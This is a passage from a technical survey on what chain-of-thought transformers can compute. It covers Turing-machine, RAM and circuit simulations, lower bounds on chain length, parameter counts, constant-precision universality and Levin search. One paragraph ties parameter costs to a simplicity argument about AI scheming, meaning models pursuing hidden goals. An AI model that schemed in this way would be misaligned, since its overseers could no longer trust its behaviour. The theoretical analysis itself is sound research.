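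*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) keeps the chain short but lets the network grow. Nearly all the values inside the network are −1, 0 or 1, and positions are stored as binary vectors with one bit per entry. Every so often the model writes out the head's position in binary, and between these records, successive layers add the moves made since, one at a time. Further layers use binary search to find the last write to a cell.

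The attention scores come from whole numbers, so the margins between them stay wide. If the highest score exceeds the next by β, replacing hard attention with softmax changes the attention weights by at most 2n·e^(−β) in total over n positions. With β = 20, the total change is below 0.5% even for a million positions. The remaining errors do not accumulate, because extra feed-forward layers round any value within 0.25 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the 16-bit format common in practice would be enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also wrote a program that converts Turing machines into working hard-attention transformers, and tested it on random machines.

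No single network can handle runs of every length, because the number of layers and the width both grow with the logarithm of the longest run. The number of parameters grows with the cube of that logarithm, so going from a thousand steps to a million requires only about eight times as many parameters.

| Construction | Attention | Network | Bits per number | Tokens for t machine steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
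| Merrill and Sabharwal | Averaging hard | Fixed | Grows with log t | About t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | Grows with t | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Parameters grow with (log t)³ | Grows with log log t | About t |

Brösamle and Eckstein also let the model stop from time to time, write a summary of the machine's state, head positions and tape, and continue from the summary alone. The context then only needs to be about as long as the tape the machine uses, however long the machine runs, and the total number of tokens stays proportional to the running time plus the input length.

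Their experiments with Sudoku suggest that this matters for trained models too. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search algorithm. A six-layer model learned it well with summaries, but without them it did badly on puzzles that needed chains of around 16,000 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching to 32-bit arithmetic made almost no difference. A twelve-layer model with summaries was trained only on puzzles whose full chains were at most 4,096 tokens long, and it solved 99.96 per cent of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which needed between one and nine million tokens each. In this case at least, training produced weights that worked for far longer computations than those in the training data.

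### Programs that jump around in memory

A Turing machine is a slow way to run ordinary software. Programs constantly access arbitrary places in memory, and a Turing machine has to move its head there one cell at a time. A program of t steps can therefore take about t² Turing machine steps, and the transformer has to write about as many tokens.

Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) removed most of this overhead in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* by simulating a Word RAM, the standard theoretical model of a computer that can read or write any numbered memory location in one step. Each location holds a word of w bits, where w grows with the logarithm of the input length plus running time. Whenever the program stores a value, the transformer writes the address and the new value in binary. To read a location, it uses attention to find the latest entry with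 that address.

Adding or comparing two w-bit words takes a number of tokens proportional to w, and multiplying them takes at most a number proportional to w². For a program of a million steps, w is about 20. Ignoring constant factors, the simulation takes between 20 million and 400 million tokens, compared with up to a trillion if the program is first converted to a Turing machine. For programs without multiplication, this token count is the best possible up to a constant factor, because writing a w-bit word takes about w tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

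But each version of the network modifies the plain transformer of fixed width. One uses vectors whose length grows as the square of w. The others keep the width fixed but either feed a vector back into the model at each step, instead of only a token, or add a recurrent layer, which passes a running state from each position to the next. The obstacle is converting addresses between the layer-norm hash, which attention can compare, and the binary digits in the text. It remains open whether a plain transformer of fixed width can do this efficiently.

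### Problems that need long chains

These simulations show how many tokens are enough. Proving that a shorter chain would fail is harder. Known limits on Turing machines don't apply to transformers, because a transformer reads its whole input in parallel. For example, a Turing machine needs n steps to check that n bits are all 1, but a transformer can do it with one attention head and no chain.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied unique hard attention, in which each head attends to exactly one position. They proved that, with such attention, a chain that computes the parity of n bits must have length at least proportional to n. Writing the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on therefore achieves the shortest possible chain length, up to a constant factor. (The conference version gives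 the first author's surname as Bavandpour.)

A head that looks at one position at a time can still check whether all the bits are 1s, because the whole input can influence which position it selects. To limit this influence, the proof fixes some of the input bits so that they draw the heads' attention. Every value inside the network then depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits. Fixing those bits as well, for each token in the chain, determines the entire chain and the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most of the bits are still free. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the answer, so a chain that short must be wrong on some inputs.

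The same method gives bounds for other problems:

| Problem | Tokens needed | Tokens known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | About n | About n |
| Middle digit of the product of two n-bit numbers | About n | About n log n |
| Median of n numbers | About n | About n |
| Whether a path connects two points in a directed network with V points and E links | About E log V | About E log V |

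For patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, a transformer of this kind needs no chain if the problem is in AC0. Otherwise, it needs a chain at least proportional to the input length.

Three of the four problems in the table are in TC0. Transformers with logarithmic precision and wide enough vectors can solve these three in one pass, so the bounds are specific to unique hard attention. The bounds are also worst-case. Amiri and colleagues left open whether a more powerful kind of attention could solve any of these problems with a much shorter chain that training can find. When they trained small transformers on parity, with inputs of up to 500 bits, the models succeeded only if the chain included at least about every third running parity. Few other lower bounds on chain length are known, according to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026).

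The extra tokens also have to carry information. Amiri and colleagues proved that computing parity takes more tokens than any polynomial in n if the chain contains only dots, although n informative tokens are enough. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a more general result: however the model was trained, each task has a ceiling on the accuracy a transformer can reach without using the content of its chain, and replacing the chain with filler or a restatement of the question lowers accuracy to that ceiling. A shallow computation cannot produce a chain that beats the ceiling, or even a close imitation of one, so longer inputs require more successive steps in which later tokens depend on earlier ones. As predicted, small transformers trained to compose elements of finite groups, such as permutations, were always right with their chains, at every input length, and no better than chance when the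 chains were erased.

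## When the weights must store every step

A transformer that simulates a Turing machine can use the same weights for inputs of every length, because the machine's table of rules never changes. A circuit, by contrast, is a list of gates, each with its own inputs, and a network that evaluates a particular circuit has to store that list. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers and constant precision can compute the output of any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate. The weights store the whole circuit, while the number of layers and the precision stay the same however large the circuit is.

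### One gate per token

Li and colleagues illustrate the proof with a circuit with two inputs and two gates. Gate 3 computes the NOT of input 1, and gate 4 computes the AND of input 2 and gate 3. The model reads the two input bits, then writes the value of gate 3, followed by the value of gate 4.

In GPT-2 and similar models, the position vectors are learned numbers in a table with one row per position. The construction puts the circuit in that table. Since the model at one position writes the token for the next, each row describes the next gate:

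| Position | Token at this position | Type of next gate | Address of its first input | Address of its second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | Input 2 | NOT | 1 | – |
| 3 | Value of gate 3 | AND | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the input bits are 0 and 1. At position 2, the row contains NOT and the address 1. Attention fetches the bit at position 1, which is 0, and the feed-forward layer turns it into 1. The model writes this 1 at position 3, where the row contains AND and the addresses 2 and 3. Attention now fetches two 1s, so the model writes another 1, which is the circuit's output.

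In the full proof, the attention part of the first layer fetches one input value, a, and the attention part of the second layer fetches the other, b. The row also contains a number c, which is 0 for a NOT gate and 1 for an AND gate. The second layer's feed-forward part then computes

max(0, 1 − a − c) + max(0, a + b + c − 2)

If c = 0, this equals 1 − a regardless of b, which makes it a NOT gate. If c = 1, it equals 1 only when a and b are both 1, which makes it an AND gate. These two gates are enough because a few of them can replace an OR gate.

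Attention must pick out one address among perhaps millions, and the proof works even if the network can represent only the multiples of ¼ from −3.75 to 3.75, which take 5 bits each. Each binary digit of an address has its own entry in the vector, with +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. To compare two addresses, attention keeps a running total over the digits. For each digit, it adds 3.75 if the two addresses agree and subtracts 3.75 if they differ, then subtracts another 3.75 in either case. If the addresses match, the total returns to 0 after every digit. At the first mismatch the total would fall to −7.5, but it stops at −3.75, the smallest available number. A later digit that agrees raises the total to 0, but the subtraction that follows returns it to −3.75.

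The right position therefore scores 0 and every other position scores −3.75. Softmax exponentiates these scores, giving e⁰ = 1 and e^(−3.75) ≈ 0.02. The second value rounds to 0, so all the attention goes to the right position.

Merrill and Sabharwal's layer-norm hash needs more bits per number as the run gets longer, whereas this construction needs a longer vector, with three more entries for every extra binary digit in the addresses. It also avoids averaging over many positions, which is hard at low precision. Li and colleagues point out that BF16, a common 16-bit format, has no number between 256 and 258, so a model that uses it cannot give exactly equal weight to 257 positions.

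### Forty-three bits per gate

Li and colleagues do not give the table's size, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose a circuit has a million gates and few enough inputs that a 20-bit address can identify any gate or input. Each gate's row holds two addresses, which take 40 bits, and the gate's type (AND, OR, NOT, or the constant TRUE or FALSE), which takes 3 bits. At 43 bits per gate, the table takes 43 million bits, or about 5 megabytes.

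The table in the proof is less compact. Each row has 66 numbers of 5 bits, including the position's own address and some blank working space, so a million rows take 330 million bits. The matrices in the network's two layers contain only about 52,000 numbers, which are the same for every circuit with 20-bit addresses, so nearly everything specific to the computation is in the position table.

For a circuit with T gates, the table has about T rows and each address takes about log T bits, so the table's size in bits is proportional to T log T. Doubling the number of gates therefore slightly more than doubles the number of bits of weights needed.

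The Turing machine's nine rules took 45 bits, but a circuit that adds one to a binary number needs about four gates per digit, one to pass on the carry and three to work out the new digit. For a million-digit number, that is four million gates with 23-bit addresses, or about 200 million bits, and a number with one more digit needs a different table.

The same happens with any other algorithm. Pippenger and Fischer proved in 1979 that a circuit with about t log t gates can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine. If we convert the machine to such a circuit and store the circuit in a position table, the table takes about t(log t)² bits of weights.

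### Uniform and non-uniform constructions

Transformer constructions, like circuit families, can be uniform or non-uniform. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation is uniform in the strongest sense, because it uses the same weights for every input length. Li and colleagues use a non-uniform definition of what a transformer can solve with T written steps. Suitable weights must exist for each input length n, but the weights for different lengths can be unrelated.

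With polynomially many tokens, these transformers can therefore solve every problem that has polynomial-size circuits, including some that no algorithm can solve. Suppose we number all computer programs and ask, for an input of length n, whether program n ever halts. All inputs of the same length have the same answer, so for each length a single gate that always outputs TRUE or always outputs FALSE is enough. The right weights therefore exist for every n, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can work out all the answers, so the weights supply information that no amount of written reasoning could have produced.

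One way to exclude such cases is to require that a single efficient procedure generate the weights for every n. Li and colleagues note that the transformers can then solve exactly the problems in P. The table still has a row for every gate, but it can be described briefly by giving the procedure and the number n. To generate the table for adding one, the procedure only has to repeat the same four gates with shifted addresses.

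The table for a million-digit number occupies about 200 million bits in the network, but its description length might be only a few hundred bits, because a short program could print it. The larger figure is the relevant one for the simplicity argument about scheming if training favours simple algorithms because they leave more parameters free for other uses. A short description frees parameters only if the network can expand it while running.

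Li and colleagues defend the non-uniform setting as realistic because nobody has scaled real models to inputs of unlimited length, and developers often enlarge a model to handle longer ones. A model with a learned position table needs extra parameters for longer inputs anyway. But they acknowledge that such a model cannot learn a row for a position that never occurs in its training data. If its algorithm depends on the table, the model will fail on longer inputs. Many newer models compute their position vectors from a fixed formula, so they would have to store the circuit elsewhere, such as in the feed-forward layers.

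### Most circuits have no short description

No design could reduce the storage much below T log T bits for circuits in general, because there are too many different circuits for far fewer bits to distinguish.

In 1958 Oleg Lupanov proved that about 2ᵐ/m gates are enough to compute any function from m bits to one bit. There are 2 to the power 2ᵐ such functions, since each of the 2ᵐ possible inputs can have either answer. If T = 2ᵐ/m, then T log₂ T is roughly 2ᵐ. Circuits with about T gates can therefore compute about 2 to the power T log₂ T different functions.

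A fixed network design with b bits of weights allows at most 2ᵇ different networks. Each network computes just one function if it always picks the most probable token and gives its answer after a fixed number of steps. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* that running a set of next-token generators for many steps cannot produce more functions than there are generators in the set. To cover all the functions, b must therefore be at least about T log₂ T, however many tokens the networks write.

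For a million gates this comes to about 20 million bits, so the 43-million-bit list is only about twice as long as it has to be. Most of the excess comes from numbering the gates. The same circuit can be listed with its gates in different orders, and some of the bits specify which order was used.

Li and colleagues use a similar count to prove that writing more tokens cannot always make up for a narrow network. If a network's vectors grow in length only with log n, and the number of tokens it writes is limited to any fixed power of n, there is always a problem that it cannot solve but that a network with longer vectors can solve in a single pass. This problem is evaluating a logical formula with a very large number of arbitrarily chosen clauses. The clauses can all be checked in parallel, so the narrow network fails because it has too little room to store them, not because the problem needs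 serial computation.

The counting argument applies to typical circuits, which are wired more or less at random. It sets no such minimum for circuits that a short program can generate, such as those for algorithms that people write down and possibly those for strategic reasoning. The argument also assumes that the prompt contains only the circuit's input. If the prompt also describes the circuit, the weights don't have to store it.

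The argument shows that the circuit theorem does not imply that few weights are enough in general. Chain of thought lets a transformer compute more steps, but for most circuits the transformer needs many weights to carry out those steps.

### A separate rule for every step

A model can compute circuits step by step without attention. Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that linear rules can carry out any efficient computation if they write intermediate tokens. A linear rule scores each possible next token with a weighted sum over the text so far, then writes the token with the highest score. A single rule cannot even compute whether two bits differ, but a chain of rules can, because picking the highest score at each step is a nonlinear operation.

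In Malach's model, unlike in a language model, each step of the chain has its own rule with its own weights. This makes it straightforward to simulate a circuit of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. The rule for each step contains the weights of the corresponding gate.

Learning separate rules also takes more training examples. Malach assumes that the training data show the whole chain, and treats each step as a separate learning problem. To get every step of a 1,000-step chain right 99 per cent of the time, the guarantee requires an error rate of at most 0.001 per cent at each step. The number of examples needed is roughly inversely proportional to the permitted error, so it grows in proportion to the length of the chain. Joshi and colleagues showed that this growth is unavoidable when every step has its own rule.

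If all the steps share one rule, every token in a chain is an example of the same function. Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of chains needed to learn it then grows at most logarithmically with their length. Later work removed this dependence on length. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) does so with a simple method that trains several generators on random samples of the chains and chooses each token by a vote among them. For a two-token vocabulary, the number of chains needed depends on how complex the generator is but not on how long it runs.

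This saves a lot when a simple generator can carry out a long computation. For circuits, though, the generator must become more complex as the circuit grows.

### One linear rule for every step

It is difficult to use a single linear rule for a whole circuit because the rule's weights depend only on how far back each token is. One weight applies to the latest token, another to the token before it, and so on. Suppose four gates write their values at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. The three connections between consecutive gates each span one step, so they would all have to use the same weight, even if the circuit requires three different ones.

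Joshi and colleagues found a way around this, but the size of their rule and the length of the chain both grow exponentially with the circuit's depth. They left open whether a more efficient construction exists. Magen, Joshi and Vardi presented one in October 2026, in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. A neuron here is a weighted sum followed by a fixed function, such as a threshold. They proved that one neuron, applied repeatedly to its own output, can simulate any feed-forward circuit made of neurons of the same type. Neither the neuron's size nor the length of the chain depends on the circuit's depth.

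Spacing the gates unevenly solves this. If the four gates write at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, the six distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. No distance occurs twice, so each connection gets its own weight. Mathematicians call a set of numbers with this property a Sidon set. In 1941, Paul Erdős and Pál Turán showed how to construct a Sidon set of s numbers, none larger than a constant times s².

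The neuron must write 0 at the steps between those reserved for gates, so the input includes a single 1 that moves one place further back after each new token and is multiplied by a different weight each time. At a step reserved for a gate, that weight is the constant term in the gate's sum. At any other step, it is a large negative number, which forces the output to 0. The same fixed procedure spaces out the input in a similar way for all circuits of a given size.

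The table compares the constructions for a circuit with s threshold gates, n inputs and depth L. The example has 100 gates, 10 inputs and depth 5.

| Construction | Rules | Tokens written | Weights in total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malach | One per step | s | s(n + s) | 100 tokens, 11,000 weights |
| Joshi and colleagues | One | Up to (s + 2)ᴸ(n + 1) | Up to 2(s + 2)ᴸ(n + 1) | Up to 120 billion tokens, 240 billion weights |
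| Magen and colleagues | One | About s² | About ns + s² | About 10,000 tokens, 11,000 weights, ignoring constant factors |

The single neuron has about as many weights as Malach's hundred separate rules combined, since s(n + s) = ns + s². Sharing one rule across all the steps moves the circuit's weights into one long vector without reducing their number. Magen and colleagues state that their results "do not establish parameter compression".

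They also argue, but do not prove, that a much shorter vector is unlikely to work for every circuit. A circuit with s gates and n inputs can have about ns + s²/2 connections, each with its own weight, and a general method must handle circuits whose weights contain no redundancy. If each gate has only two inputs, almost every entry in the vector is either zero or the same large negative number, but listing the positions of the other weights still takes a number of bits proportional to s log s, as in the transformer's position table.

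Magen and colleagues also trained a neuron of this kind to copy an image classifier, using 4,000 traces that contained the values of all the classifier's internal units. The neuron agreed with the classifier on 99.5 per cent of test images, and each was right on about 72 per cent. Although it was a single neuron, it was not a small model, because its vector had an entry for every connection in the classifier.

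The single neuron can also simulate Turing machines, but only by way of circuits. For a machine that runs for t steps on an input shorter than t, the vector's length is about t², ignoring logarithmic factors. A run a thousand times longer therefore needs a vector about a million times longer. Some growth is unavoidable for long computations that use a lot of memory, because a linear rule with d weights depends only on the last d tokens. With a two-token vocabulary, it can carry at most d bits from one step to the next. Attention can use any earlier token without a separate weight for each distance, which is why Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer can use the same weights for the shorter and longer runs.

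## Fixed-size transformers that can run any program

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer uses the same weights for every input length, but the numbers inside it need more bits as the run gets longer. Li and Wang (2025) removed this requirement in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. They proved that for any Turing machine there is a transformer with a fixed number of parameters, each with a fixed number of bits, that simulates the machine on inputs of any length. Only the context window, the stretch of recent text that attention can reach, has to grow.

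Merrill and Sabharwal's network needs high precision because it has to search for the last visit to a tape cell, which could be anywhere in the text. Li and Wang arrange the computation so that the required symbol is always the same distance back.

### A context window that works as a queue

Li and Wang's proof uses a Post machine. Like a Turing machine, it has a finite table of rules, but its memory is a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue, looks up the rule for that symbol and the machine's current state, adds a symbol at the back and moves to a new state. In their version, the queue stays the same length.

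For example, a Post machine can add one to 3 if the queue holds the binary digits with the units first, followed by an end marker:

| Queue | State | Removes | Adds | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 # | *carry* | 1 | 0 | *carry* |
| 1 0 # 0 | *carry* | 1 | 0 | *carry* |
| 0 # 0 0 | *carry* | 0 | 1 | *copy* |
| # 0 0 1 | *copy* | # | # | *halt* |

The queue ends as 0 0 1 #, which is 4 with the units first.

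A Post machine can simulate any Turing machine by keeping the tape in the queue. When the Turing machine's head moves right, the next cell is already at the front. When the head moves left, the cell it needs has just gone to the back, so the Post machine has to move the other cells from the front to the back, one at a time, until that cell returns to the front. If the tape has s cells, one step of the Turing machine can therefore take about s steps of the Post machine.

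In the transformer, the context window serves as the queue. Each token consists of a symbol and a state, and the window holds the last s tokens. The oldest token contains the symbol at the front of the queue, and the newest contains the current state. The model computes the next token from only these two, and the oldest then drops out of the window.

The position encoding, the vector that marks where each token is, lets attention find the oldest token in the window. One of its entries is 2 for the token s − 1 places back, 1 for the newest token and 0 for the others. The attention scores equal these numbers, so hard attention selects the oldest token and fetches its symbol. The feed-forward part then looks up the rule. If the text is still shorter than s tokens, no token has a 2, so attention selects the newest one. The feed-forward part then writes a blank, which pads the input until the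 window is full.

The network has one layer and one attention head, and its query, key and value matrices contain six nonzero entries in total. Only the feed-forward part and the vocabulary depend on the simulated machine.

### Window length and memory

Li and Wang also proved that transformers of constant size with a window of about s tokens solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s cells of memory, where s is at least the input length so that the window can hold the input. The queue construction shows that this window is long enough to simulate the Turing machine. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing the last s tokens, using about s more cells to compute the next token, and deleting the oldest.

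In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the context window must hold every token written so far, so it grows with running time. Many problems need far more time than memory. For example, in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes round a warehouse, a program can search for a solution with a modest amount of memory, but computer scientists believe some Sokoban puzzles take exponentially many steps.

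With a window of polynomial length, Li and Wang's transformers solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. PSPACE contains P and is probably much larger. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers solve only the problems in P when they write polynomially many tokens, whereas Li and Wang put no limit on the number of tokens. A run that halts never repeats a window, because the same window always leads to the same continuation, but it can still be very long, since ten possible tokens and a window of 100 tokens give 10¹⁰⁰ different windows.

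### Fewer tokens per step

The queue makes the simulation slow. Simulating a Turing machine that runs for t steps on s cells takes up to about t × s tokens, so a million steps on a thousand cells can take a billion tokens.

The number of tokens also depends on the window's length, which is set in advance, and not on how much memory a run uses. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that earlier work sometimes overlooked this difference. If the window is a million tokens long, Li and Wang's model must first fill it with blanks, and every left move then takes about a million tokens, even if the computation needs only ten cells.

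Li and Wang reduced the overhead in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (December 2025). They represent the tape as two stacks, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for the cells to the right. Moving the head moves a symbol from the top of one stack to the top of the other. Each stack consists of several levels of queues, whose lengths grow by a constant factor from one level to the next. The top of the stack is in the shortest queues, which rotate quickly. Symbols move between longer queues only when a level fills up or runs empty, which happens less often the longer the queues are.

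With m levels, each step of the Turing machine takes about s^(1/m) tokens on average, instead of s. A machine with one tape needs 6m queues, and the transformer needs one attention head for each. Every token has to contain one symbol for each queue, so the vocabulary grows very quickly. These are the figures for a tape of a million cells, ignoring constant factors:

| Construction | Attention heads | Tokens per machine step | Combinations of symbols in one token |
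|---|---|---|---|
| One queue | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| Two levels | 12 | 1,000 | 531,441 |
| Three levels | 18 | 100 | About 390 million |
| Six levels | 36 | 10 | About 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The last column assumes three possible symbols per queue, and the full vocabulary is larger because each token also contains the state. All these transformers have constant size in the theorem's sense, which is that they don't grow with the input. But the fast ones are far too big to build as described. Li and Wang note that large language models have thousands of heads, and that with 6,000 heads the factor s^(1/m) would be at most 2 for any realistic tape. In their construction, though, that model's vocabulary size would be a number with more than 2,800 digits. Writing the symbols as separate tokens might avoid this, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

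Each head reads from one fixed distance back, so the model can produce a token in constant time, however long the window is. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) extends the construction to a transformer that runs its layers L times before writing each token. The looping divides both the window length and the number of tokens by about L, up to a limit that depends on the tape length.

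### Programs in the prompt

The theorem gives a transformer for each Turing machine, including a universal one. As Li and Wang point out, a single transformer of constant size can therefore compute anything computable, provided that the prompt contains a suitable program.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already built such a transformer in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, although its precision grows with the length of the run. The transformer's programs are lists of instructions for a machine with two tapes. An instruction can move a head, write a 0 or a 1, halt, or jump to another instruction if the current cell contains a given digit. The system uses 23 different tokens.

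The following program adds a 1 to the end of a row of 1s on tape A. The head starts on the leftmost 1.

| Instruction | What it does | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Move right | AR |
| 1 | If this cell contains 1, jump back to instruction 0 | A? − @ |
| 2 | Write 1 | A1 |
| 3 | Halt | # |

The single minus sign means "one instruction back". Jumps use a row of plus or minus signs because a fixed vocabulary cannot have a separate token for every distance.

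If the tape contains 11, the transformer writes AR, then = − @ to record a jump back by one instruction. It then writes AR again. This time the cell is blank, so it doesn't jump and writes a slash, followed by A1 and #. The tape now contains 111. (The real system represents each input digit with two cells, which this example leaves out.) The program works for a row of any length. It has six tokens of at most 5 bits each, so it takes at most 30 bits, all in the prompt.

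The chain of thought records the instructions carried out so far. To find the current instruction, the transformer adds up the jumps and ordinary steps in that record and looks up the resulting position in the prompt. It finds the symbol under a head much as Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer does. The input is written in the same form, as the moves and writes that would have put it on the tape, so the transformer needs no separate way to read it.

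With this method, t steps of a two-tape Turing machine take about t tokens, and t steps of a machine with more tapes take about t log t. The margins between attention scores can shrink as the inverse fifth power of the text's length, so a million tokens require about 100 bits per number, ignoring constants. Translating a two-tape Turing machine turns each state into 27 instructions, so a 20-state machine becomes a program of 541 instructions, and some jumps may need hundreds of plus or minus signs.

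### Gemini 1.5 Pro as a universal machine

These constructions use weights chosen by hand. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) tested a trained model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

Schuurmans and colleagues used a Lag system, a kind of string-rewriting system that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. At each step, it looks up the string's first two symbols in a table of rules, adds the result to the end and deletes the first symbol. The researchers translated a small universal Turing machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. They put all the rules into Gemini's system prompt and gave it one pair of symbols at a time. A simple outer loop stored the string and added the model's output to the end.

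Gemini applied all 2,027 rules correctly. Its input is always the fixed system prompt and two symbols, so these tests cover every case that can occur in a run of any length. This holds as long as the model always gives the same output for the same input, which the researchers ensured by setting the sampling temperature to zero and fixing the random seeds.

Of the rules, 2,011 write one symbol and 16 write two. Without those 16, the string could never get longer, because each step would delete one symbol and add one. The system's memory would then be limited to a size proportional to the length of its input.

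The simulation is extremely slow. Each rule replaces a symbol after looking at the one to its right, so information can only travel left. The system treats the string as a circle of n symbols, and moving the Turing machine's head one cell to the left takes 2n steps. To move the head one cell to the right, a marker has to travel left almost all the way round. To stop it in the right place, the system uses a second marker that advances once for each circuit of the first. A right move takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps, which for a string of 100 symbols means 980,400 calls to Gemini.

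The experiment shows that a trained model could look up rules in its prompt without error. It doesn't show that Gemini's weights contained a universal program, since the rules were in the prompt. Schuurmans and colleagues also conjectured, without proof, that almost any language model with random weights is already universal, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people.

### A universal machine in 180 bits

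The universal machine behind the experiment, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009, has 15 states and 2 symbols, so its table has 30 entries. One entry is an instruction to halt. Each of the others specifies one of 15 next states, one of two symbols and one of two directions, which makes 60 possibilities, or 61 with halting. Each entry therefore fits into 6 bits, and the whole table takes 180 bits.

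The size depends heavily on the format. The Lag system simulates the same machine, but its 2,027 rules take about 55,000 bits to list in full, because most rules contain three symbols and each symbol takes 9 bits. That is roughly 300 times as many bits as the table the rules were generated from.

The small table also makes programs longer and slower. Before this machine can run a program, someone has to translate it into a bi-tag system, which is another way of rewriting strings from front to back, and then encode that in binary. The resulting string can be much longer than the original program, and its bits have to be stored too.

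According to the survey *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), small universal Turing machines that work through bi-tag systems take up to about t⁶ steps to simulate t steps of another Turing machine. For a thousand steps, that is up to about 10¹⁸, ignoring constant factors. Somewhat larger universal machines need only about t² steps, or a million in this example. The best known bound for many small machines was exponential until *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines* (2006) reduced it to about t⁸(log t)⁴.

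### A machine that searches for programs

Li and Wang remark that the prompt doesn't need to contain a program for the task, because the transformer could simulate a machine that finds one. The machine could use Levin search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973. This method tries every possible program and can solve any problem whose answers are easy to check.

The short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains the idea behind Levin search with two algorithms. If it is unclear which is faster for a problem, a computer can alternate between them and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does the same with all programs, but it gives shorter programs more time, so that a program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total.

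*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version of Levin search for a serial computer. It works in rounds, doubling the time budget after each one. In every round, it runs each program up to a certain length for its share of the budget and checks its answer. If a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, the search takes about 2^(l+1) × t steps.

The factor 2^(l+1) is the same for every instance of a problem, so in theory Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor. That factor is about two million for a 20-bit program and 2.5 × 10³⁰ for a 100-bit one. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would take about 80,000 years for each step of the 100-bit program. Marcus Hutter's algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* also searches through proofs about programs, which removes the large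 factor but adds an even larger fixed number of steps at the start.

A small set of weights can therefore contain a procedure that would eventually find a good algorithm for any problem whose answers can be checked. We can infer little from this about what a real model could do with so few bits, because the search would not finish in a realistic time unless the algorithm were very short. The search also needs a quick way to check answers, which exists for mathematical proofs and puzzles but not for many practical decisions.

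### Growing models and fixed systems

Theorists usually summarise these results by calling transformers Turing-complete, meaning they can compute anything a Turing machine can. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of the proofs describe a family of models, with a longer window or more precise numbers for longer inputs, rather than a single transformer. Cui and colleagues compare this to circuits, where a separate circuit for each input length does not amount to one universal computer. In their table of earlier proofs, every construction lets the window grow, and only those of Malach and of Li and Wang keep the precision constant.

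A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision. When the text gets too long, other software decides what the model receives next. Cui and colleagues call this context management, and show that it largely determines what the whole system can compute:

| What happens when the text outgrows the window | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| A summary replaces older text | At most what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can |
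| The window moves along a stored string, and the model adds one token to the end at each step | Exactly what a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input length |
| The same, but the model can add two tokens at each step | Anything a Turing machine can |
| The model reads and writes an external memory | Anything a Turing machine can |

The second and third rows build on the Lag system results of Schuurmans and colleagues. The system in the first row reads its input once from left to right and keeps only what fits in the window, so it cannot recognise arbitrarily long palindromes or check the addition of arbitrarily long numbers.

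This limit matters less in practice than it may seem. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a window of 256,000 tokens can hold more than four million bits, and a machine with that much memory can do a great deal. A laptop also has a fixed amount of memory, but it can use a bigger disk with the same processor, whereas a transformer with a longer window is strictly a different function. Adding external memory removes this difference, and many current AI agents have such memory because they can read and write files. But Cui and colleagues note that if the surrounding software can run arbitrary programs, the system is Turing-complete regardless of what the transformer does.

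The Gemini result still holds despite the objection, because the same model with the same short prompt handles every step and the string outside the model can grow. The theorems of Merrill and Sabharwal, Qiu and colleagues, and Li and Wang hold in a weaker form. For any given resource limit, one fixed transformer works for every input that stays within it. The limit is on running time for Merrill and Sabharwal and for Qiu and colleagues, since all the tokens have to stay in the window. For Li and Wang, the limit is on memory, so even a fixed model can run for an enormous number of steps.

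The objection also doesn't affect the size of the program. In all three constructions, longer runs need more room for data or more precise numbers, but the rules stay the same.

Li and Wang's position encodings are a borderline case, because they change with the window. The entry that marks the oldest token has to move whenever s changes, and the developer has to know in advance how much memory the computation will need. Li and Wang count the encoding as part of the architecture rather than as learned parameters, so they can call the model's size constant. They list an encoding that adapts to an unknown memory requirement as an open problem.

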